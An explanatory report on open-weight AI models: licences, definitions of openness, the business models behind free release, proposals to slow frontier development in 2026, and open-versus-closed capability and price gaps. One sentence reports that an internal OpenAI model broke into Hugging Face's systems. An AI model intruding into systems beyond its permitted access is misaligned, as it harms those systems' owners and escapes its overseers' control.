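# Open-weight AI models and proposals to slow AI development: what free release does to the incentives

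## Open weights, paid access and what "slowing down" means

Companies offer the large AI models they build in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own computers and charge people to use it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest systems. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta made this practice prominent with its Llama models in 2023, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now publish most of the widely used downloadable models.

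In 2026 the older debate about openness widened to include speed, as staff and executives of the leading AI companies began to argue that their models' capabilities were growing faster than anyone could make them safe, and that the industry or governments should slow that growth. A government can order a company to switch off a service, but it cannot recall model weights already copied onto thousands of machines. Free release may therefore change who gains and loses from a slowdown, and how much it does so depends partly on the kind of release and the kind of slowdown.

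### How developers make, run and sell a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. The model produces nonsense at first. To train it, the developer runs huge quantities of text through it on thousands of specialised chips, while a program adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. *The Rise of Open Weights*, by the software consultancy Scott Logic, collects estimates that the training run cost about $4 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and about $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. After training, what the model learned is in the weights, so whoever holds them can run it without the training text.

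Running a finished model, which is called inference, means using chips to process a user's text through the weights and produce an answer. One answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training run cost, but the expense recurs with every request, and somebody has to own or rent the chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at its release, has 2.8 trillion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, including its weights) and fills 1.56 terabytes, so few people who download it could run it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted seven companies already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The weights are free to download, but the computing costs money. A chat service that is free to use, meanwhile, may run on a model nobody outside the company can inspect.

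Those seven companies sell K3 the way OpenAI sells its own models, through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a request over the internet, the host runs the model, and the customer pays by the amount of text processed, without receiving the weights. OpenAI set the pattern with GPT-3, which it offered through a public API while keeping the weights and technical details to itself. The host can watch how people use the model, refuse requests, raise the price or end the service, as the news site Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out.

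Even so, developers can copy some of a closed model's ability through its API by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, researchers trained it further on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations to make Vicuna, a chatbot that came close to ChatGPT in conversation. Two years later, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's API for distillation, against the terms of service, though Scott Logic notes that they never disclosed the evidence. Companies disagree about when distillation stops being ordinary practice. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had joined by August, defended distillation as a widely used technique and called for legal action only against unlawful extraction. Anthropic,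 which did not sign, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

### Degrees of openness

With hosted access, outsiders get only the model's answers. A developer can go one step further and publish the weights, but attach conditions that matter commercially. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, for example, lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the model. But a company that offers others access to language models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use. Meta's earlier Llama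 2 licence similarly required companies with 700 million or more monthly users to ask for special terms, a threshold that covered Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon and almost no one else.

Permissive licences drop most of these restrictions. The French company Mistral has released weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and resale with few conditions. The line between permissive and restrictive licences is a little blurred. Moonshot released its earlier model, Kimi K2, under the permissive MIT licence with one addition, which requires very large products to show the model's name. The licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB still classes this version as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. K3's clause on hosting businesses moved Moonshot out of that category.

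A full release includes what is needed to make the model, as well as its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and then published the weights, the data and the training code. Releases like this are rare, which is why most "open" models are not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

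The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. So that people can fully exercise these freedoms, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep data private if it cannot lawfully share them.

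Many releases fail the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI because of their licence. K3 would, since its licence requires large hosting businesses to ask permission. Many more fail because they leave out required materials. jacobhaimes's blog post *Open source AI is a lie, but it doesn't have to be* points out that Mistral releases weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but holds back other things that went into making them. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when volunteers tried out the definition on real models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The Initiative does not treat those results as certifications, and the models are now old, but the pattern has held. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found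 that none shipped the required account of its data.

Some critics think even this standard is too weak. The security writer Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is to a neural network what source code is to a program, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not usually go back to its training data, and that a stricter rule would shut open source out of fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing data. Schneier's argument is stronger for reproducing or auditing a model, because a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data, while the Initiative's is stronger for adapting one. Llama and similar models meet neither standard, so "open-weight" is the accurate name for them. Moonshot itself uses that name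 for K3.

For a slowdown, whether the weights have been released matters more than the details of the definition. The signatories of the Microsoft letter, who want governments to leave open weights alone, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Moonshot could pursue a large American hosting company that ignored its licence, but it could not remove the copies. Full release matters because someone who has the code and data as well as the weights can build a comparable model from scratch, given enough chips, rather than just run and adapt the existing one.

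### What people mean by a slowdown

"Slowing down" covers proposals that have little in common. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces the text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes something far milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under what he calls pacing, companies continue training but take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm this. Proposals also differ in who does the slowing and what exactly they hold back.

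The simplest case is one firm delaying its own work. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first phase of training, for its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for similar reasons, and that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such delays slow the firm, but whether they slow the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, depends on its rivals. If they carry on, the main result is a change in who leads, and six weeks is a significant loss when the leading American companies are often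 only a few months apart.

The case for an agreement among firms is that each lab does better by pressing on whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard model of this problem. In a letter dated 4 September, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for frontier developers, tied joint pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It drew on a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if such tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Competitors who agree to restrain themselves may break antitrust law, so Amodei has suggested that the US government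 issue waivers. An agreement also binds only those who join it, and a developer in another country that gives its weights away has no obvious reason to join.

A legal limit on training or on self-improvement does not depend on anyone's consent. Self-improvement means using AI models to build more capable AI models, which Amodei believes began to speed up progress sharply around the summer of 2026. The law he proposed in November would let regulators block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Such a limit would restrict capability before a company sells a model or publishes its weights.

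A limit on release applies to a model that already exists. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced technology, fearing that its ability to find software vulnerabilities could destabilise the financial system. Customers could not use the models concerned, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for weeks, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

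The June order shows how a rule can restrict release without slowing development. It governed who could use finished models, and under such a restriction a company can still use its chips to train the next model, and its researchers can still use the restricted one. Danger can also arise before release. In July, an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A limit on release therefore slows development only if the lost sales or lost user feedback hold back research.

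One provision in Amodei's proposed law would do the reverse. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Meanwhile, it could sell the new model to anyone, provided the model had passed the law's separate tests, so the rule would delay the successor but not the new model's release. The difference between the two rules is large but manageable for a developer that sells access. A limit on release gives a developer that publishes weights a starker choice, because it cannot let users in gradually or withdraw their access later.

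### How the two debates met in 2026

Openness and speed are separate questions, as Il Foglio observed when OpenAI backed both of July's open letters, but they repeatedly came up together over the next few months. On 16 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best closed ones (Fortune, 2026). On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published the first letter, which urged Washington not to restrict open weights. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies released the second, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown but did not yet ask for one (text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). On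 30 November he proposed legislation, and within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

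## How developers earn money from paid access and from free release

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have both proposed limits on AI progress, earn most of their money by selling access to closed models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which led July's letter defending open weights, earn most of theirs from chips, software, server rental and advertising. A company's commercial motive doesn't make its argument wrong, but it helps predict what the company will do when circumstances change, including whether it will keep publishing weights.

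### How a closed lab recovers a training run

A closed lab pays for a training run before it has anything to sell. It earns the money back by charging customers more for each request than the request costs in chips and electricity. In June 2026, while the White House was restricting Anthropic's newest models, Dean Ball of the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional wrote that labs recoup a significant fraction of a model's cost in the few months after release (quoted in Willison 2026). Then, he wrote, the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. He complained that every week of government delay shortened the period in which labs could recoup their costs.

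Amodei has suggested judging each model as though it were a separate company, an idea Dubach examines in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A lab's annual losses can grow even when every model brings in more than it cost to train. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. If the lab spends $1 billion on the successor during the same year, its accounts show a loss of $800 million. If the successor also brings in twice its cost while the lab spends $10 billion on a third model, that year's loss is $8 billion.

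Dubach questions whether the third model has time to bring in the required $20 billion before a free rival of similar quality arrives. If the money came in evenly over a year and a rival wiped out the margin after six months, the lab would only get its $10 billion back. If the rival arrived after four months, the lab would lose a third of that $10 billion. Real margins don't vanish overnight, so the true loss would be smaller, but a few months still matter a lot.

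The evidence on whether models earn back their development costs is mixed. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI kept about 30% of GPT-5's revenue after paying for computing, and barely broke even after also paying for salaries and marketing. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after only four months, too short a time to recover what it had spent on research and development in the four months before launch.

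Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, shows a healthier business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which left about 85 cents of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents, or nearly $11 billion, while computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic said that demand exceeded its computing capacity throughout, and this shortage probably held down its serving costs. So the model business can pay for its own research, at least for a lab whose customers want more than it can supply.

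The filing also supports Ball's account of timing. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This doesn't prove that older models lose their margins, because customers switching to each new version would produce the same figure. It does show that Anthropic would have little to sell if it stopped releasing models and its rivals didn't. The company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to prices. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026.

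Labs can protect themselves by selling something harder to copy than model access. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab far ahead of everyone should sell its model at a high markup, while labs that are roughly level should sell products built on their models, as Anthropic does with its programming tool Claude Code. A lab with a narrow lead might keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't match, an idea Sam Altman has disavowed.

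The analyst Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, gives the economic reason for selling products. Profits move from the parts of an industry that customers can easily swap to the parts that work well only together. He had expected this to favour Anthropic and OpenAI, because an AI agent depends on a close fit between the model and its "harness", the software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. He is now less sure, because he managed, with difficulty, to build a harness himself, and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella told him that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would run on one that accepts many models. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* is more optimistic about the labs. Its analysts think that usage data, concentrated talent and cheaper computing are giving the labs lasting advantages, though they list widely adopted open models at or near the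 frontier among the things that would prove them wrong.

Free models threaten Anthropic more directly than they threaten Google or Meta, which have other businesses. On 27 July Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He asked for a crackdown on distillation, tighter controls on chip exports, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The newsletter AI Central observes that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial interests, since chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in training. The safety tests would also apply to Anthropic.

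### Giving away the model to sell something else

Two products are complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises sales of the other. A company that sells one can therefore gain by making the other free, or by commoditising it, which means making it so cheap and interchangeable that nobody earns much from it.

Suppose a customer pays $10 for each job an AI model does, of which $4 covers chips, power and servers and $6 is the lab's margin. For 100 jobs, the customer spends $1,000 and the lab keeps $600 of it. Then somebody publishes a free model that is about as good. Any host can run it, so competition pushes the price towards $4. If the price reaches $4 and the customer buys 250 jobs, total spending is still $1,000, but all of it now goes to the companies that sell and run the chips.

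This works only under several conditions. Customers must buy many more jobs once the price falls, because if they still bought only 100, the hardware sellers would gain nothing. The sponsor also needs a strong position in its own market, or competition there will lower prices and customers will get the gain. Finally, the sponsor's share of the extra profit must exceed the cost of the model, which is hard to achieve when competitors sell the same complement and contribute nothing to the model.

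Nvidia meets these conditions better than anyone, because downloaded models need chips to run on and it dominates the AI chip market. Il Foglio reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion to building open models. The computer scientist Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, also points to a defensive motive. If many companies train and run models, none of them will be big enough to design its own chips. The worry is realistic, since Anthropic already uses Amazon and Google chips alongside those from Nvidia and AMD. But the big closed labs also buy huge amounts of hardware, so Nvidia does best when they keep spending heavily and have plenty of competitors.

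Several cheap models appeared within eight days in July. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, said that month in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* that two or three dominant labs with 90% margins on inference would be bad for every other layer of the industry. He said more competition among models would help power companies, chipmakers, cloud hosts and software firms.

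Microsoft, one such host, rents out servers and sells Copilot. Nadella told Thompson that customers could take an open-weight model from the hosting company Fireworks, tune it and put it into Copilot. Microsoft earns from the servers and the software whichever model the customer picks. Cloud companies' interests are more mixed than Nvidia's, though, because many of them also have a stake in a closed lab. Microsoft has a revenue-sharing deal with OpenAI, while Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models. Amazon did not sign the July letter but Google did, so a stake in Anthropic doesn't determine whether a company signed.

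Software companies gain too. Palantir, which helps governments and companies put AI to use, announced in July that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for American agencies. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had just told CNBC that charging customers by the amount of text processed had "gone completely wrong". Two days before the letter from Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 startups that it said needed cheap foreign models to stay in business.

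Companies will spend only so much on free models to increase demand for their other products. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the non-profit Ai2, thinks the strategy starts to break down when models cost closer to a trillion dollars than a hundred million. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he gives the example of Apple, which could spend hundreds of billions on a free model to make its devices more useful but has chosen not to. The $26 billion from Nvidia is a large sum for open models, but far less than a trillion.

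### Meta's route from open to closed and partway back

Meta sells advertising, so a free model that takes customers from OpenAI or Google weakens a rival's main product at little cost to Meta's own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to invest in research, as it would for closed providers (Fortune, 2025). The industry analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that a company deciding whether to publish a model has already spent the training money, so the decision depends on how much revenue it would give up. For Meta that is close to nothing, at least for small models, because it would have won little paid business there against free models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral.

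Meta nevertheless moved away from open release. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was warning that the risks of superintelligence would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly. Llama 4 had also gone badly that year, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI group, as a closed model that ran mainly inside Meta's own apps.

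On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, again with closed weights. Five days later it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day arguing for American open models. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" (quoted in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). The trade site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and no mention of advertising. Patience thinks a reversal within five days looks more like a response to events than a strategy.

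Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion at a time, so two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. The licence is tighter than Muse Glimmer's. A business whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets the same threshold. Both developers let most people use their models for free and ask for a share from the companies that would otherwise earn the most by hosting them.

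By then Meta also had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it has kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced models, for reasons of security and performance. Zuckerberg's argument from 2024 can't fully explain this, because if publishing cost Meta nothing, it could publish Muse Wonder too. Safety may be the whole reason. But Meta now sells access to models through its own API, and it gives a steep discount to customers who let it train on their prompts. Meta gets no such data when people run a model on their own machines, and Patience thinks this data is the main thing Meta gives up by releasing a model, since it wants to build a personal agent for billions of people.

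### Releasing from behind the frontier

A company that trails the frontier gives up less by publishing its model. Few customers will pay a premium for the sixth-best model, but a free one can bring users, publicity, improvements by outsiders and download numbers to show investors. Moonshot has gained in this way, as its release of K3 in July put it at the centre of a price war with the American labs. It also sells access to its models, offering the later Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and its licence lets it seek payment from large hosts.

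Publishing weights also suits a developer that lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants its model. Even Anthropic could not meet demand in early 2026, and Chinese developers also have to work around American export controls. When Moonshot publishes weights, American hosts supply the chips. This motive is inferred from Moonshot's position, and a company looking mainly for publicity would act in much the same way. According to Patience, Meta does not have to pay for the computing when customers run its models on their own hardware.

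Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most popular Chinese open-weight families. Alibaba rents out cloud servers, so free models can bring it hosting customers, as they do for Microsoft. Lambert thinks the Qwen team came closer than anyone to the right way of building open models, by trying many small variations and learning from users. But the turmoil in the team in early 2026 didn't surprise him, because he thinks the stakes have become so high that each parent company wants to be sure its own business wins.

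A closed lab such as OpenAI can also release open models, provided that they don't compete with its best paid one. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models under the Apache 2.0 licence and its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. That October it added gpt-oss-safeguard, a version for sorting content according to a written safety policy. Lambert recalls that gpt-oss was very hard to use at launch and later became one of the most popular open models of all time. These releases keep OpenAI in touch with developers who want to run their own models, while customers who need its strongest model still have to pay.

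### Governments and believers

Some sponsors don't need a commercial return. Artzi thinks China's industrial policy probably underlies the rise of its open-model labs, since the country has a history of subsidising young industries. He adds that outsiders can't tell how independent the labs are or how much state money they receive, so this is only a reasonable guess. Other governments support AI development publicly. The United Arab Emirates supports an institute for foundation models through its university system, and Switzerland has its public consortium. Lambert suspects that such countries will choose open release because a closed model worse than the American ones would give them no real power.

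Conviction matters most at places like Ai2, which has budgets of around $100 million and publishes models so that other researchers can study them. Ball generally expects the closed American labs to do well, but he also wants open models to exist as an "insurance policy" against governments that might cut people off from AI. He doubts that goodwill from Google, Meta or the Chinese companies can sustain the supply, and thinks somebody needs to give them a reason to keep releasing models.

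### Who pays for the next free model

If a sponsor loses interest, its old models remain available, but nobody has to train the next one. Many of the reasons for free release weaken as models get better or more expensive. A company that releases its models for free because it is behind has less reason to do so once it catches up. Moonshot attached stricter terms to K3 than to its weaker predecessor, and Meta has kept its best model closed. Companies that release models to sell a complementary product may become unwilling to pay the rising cost, or decide that another company's free model works just as well.

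Volunteers can't easily fill the gap. Artzi says that contributing to open-source software takes programmers' time, while training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy. Distillation makes training cheaper, but he says open developers who use it are "hitchhiking" on the closed labs' spending. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, counted only five companies in the second quarter of 2026 that had been able to spend the billions needed for a cutting-edge model. Meta was one of them. Its free cash flow that quarter was 91% lower than a year earlier, and it plans at least $130 billion of capital spending for 2026, so even a rich sponsor has reasons to ask what a free model brings in.

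Lambert's first idea for replacement funding is to befriend a billionaire. He also thinks a consortium of large companies could contribute a few million dollars each, because none of them wants to depend on a closed lab. Ball suggests sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, which control trillions of dollars, though he dislikes the idea of a global consortium that builds AI on everyone's behalf. These arrangements would take years to set up.

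Free models probably wouldn't disappear in the meantime. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, so a modest budget buys more capability each year. Smaller sponsors could keep publishing useful models, even as those models fall further behind the best ones. Lambert says this is already happening to his own work at Ai2.

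### Who gains when the frontier moves faster

A closed lab gains from its own progress and loses from its rivals'. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. Chip sellers don't depend on any one developer winning, because all of them buy chips. When the frontier advances faster, developers behind it get stronger models to learn from, but their own releases go out of date sooner.

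| Type of developer | What it sells | Does faster frontier progress help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lab (Anthropic, OpenAI) | API access, subscriptions and products built on its models | Yes while it leads; if rivals lead, it has less time to recover each training run |
| Chip seller that publishes models (Nvidia) | Chips | Yes, since larger training runs and heavier use both need more of them |
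| Cloud host (Microsoft) | Server time and business software | Mostly, through demand for servers; less so if one lab gets far enough ahead to keep most of the profit |
| Advertising company (Meta) | Advertising, and increasingly access to its own models | Only if it keeps up, because a faster race raises its spending before it raises its revenue |
| Cloud company with its own open models (Alibaba) | Server time and hosted models | Mixed: more demand for servers, but costlier models to match |
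| Independent open-weight lab (Moonshot) | Hosted access and licences for large hosts | Mixed: better models to learn from, but its own go out of date sooner |
| Non-profit or public body (Ai2, the Swiss consortium) | Nothing, or very little | Generally no, because a fixed budget buys a model further behind the best |

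## How close a substitute a free model is for a paid one

A free model costs a closed lab money only if the lab's customers switch to it. Two products are close substitutes when a small change in the gap between their prices makes many customers switch. Customers also need a model that can do the job, whatever its price, so the same free model can be a close substitute for a paid one on some tasks and no substitute at all on others.

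### The size of the lag

The usual measure of the gap is the lag between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI combines results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening from about three months in October 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other, so "four months" can make the gap in ability sound smaller than it is. The scores are also rough. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap.

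Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, estimated the gap using data from METR, a group that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, that length was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to the data and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the closed limit is 12 hours, the open one is about 7. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours and neither will for tasks over twelve. This is generous to both, since a model at its limit still fails half the time.

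Mozilla's trends also suggest that open models are catching up, because their task length doubled every 3.9 months, faster than closed models' did. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about 11 months. If their doubling time were 4.5 months instead, they would take about 20 months, so the fit is a weak basis for a forecast. Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction.

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because nobody had published a better open model. The lag grows by a day every day until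 the next big release and then drops, so claims made in release week make open models look closest. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a customer who can't use Chinese models faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

Lags are longer in some subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and a September finding that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Part of that lag can be deliberate. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed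 cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. The published model solves 81% of the problems in one hard test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

### What the lag figures leave out

All these figures rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that a lab can train for a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely mimic it. In their own selection of tests on coding, web research and other long tasks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the combined score. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, adds that an average can hide one very bad result, and that the leading American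 labs have a better sense of which abilities matter to customers.

How close a free model appears to a paid one depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. By late November K3.1 Pro stood at 47 and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. In between, Anthropic had released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives 15% of the weight to a set of scientific computing tasks that the October version did not include, and K3.1 Pro is weak at them.

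Measuring a lag from the release date can also mislead, because a closed lab may have had the model for months before putting it on sale. Cloutier and colleagues note a 218-day gap between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI, and estimate a delay of 114 days before Anthropic released Fable. This hardly matters to customers, who can't buy an unreleased model. It matters more for a lab that uses its newest model for research, because its lead over open developers is longer than release dates suggest.

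The quality of an open-weight model can vary by host. Hosts can compress the model's weights to save memory or run it with different settings, which may reduce its accuracy. Artificial Analysis started measuring this in August by running the same tests on different hosts' versions of a model. A company that picks the cheapest host may therefore get a worse model than the one in the rankings.

### Price per token and price per task

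Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). That is cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5 but no cheaper than the closed labs' mid-priced models. GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same list price, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). Independent hosts mostly matched Moonshot's price for the earlier Kimi K3, though Doubleword charges half as much per input token for work that can wait a day.

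Some less capable open models are much cheaper. In August Willison thought DeepSeek V4 Flash might be the best value available, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. Open models also get more expensive as they improve. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, $15 for K3, and then $10 for K3.1 Pro. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first rise in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded.

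The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a job, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same job. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the average cost of a task in its index. The figures below are from July 2026, the month Kimi K3 came out. Most come from Artificial Analysis (2026) on K3 and from its comparison of that month's other releases, which found closed models that were cheaper than an open one. The figure for Fable 5 is from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

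| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.04 |

Kimi K3 was much cheaper than Fable 5 but only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. Two closed models cost less than the open GLM-5.2 at the same score of 51. Only DeepSeek had a much lower price, and it was well behind on ability.

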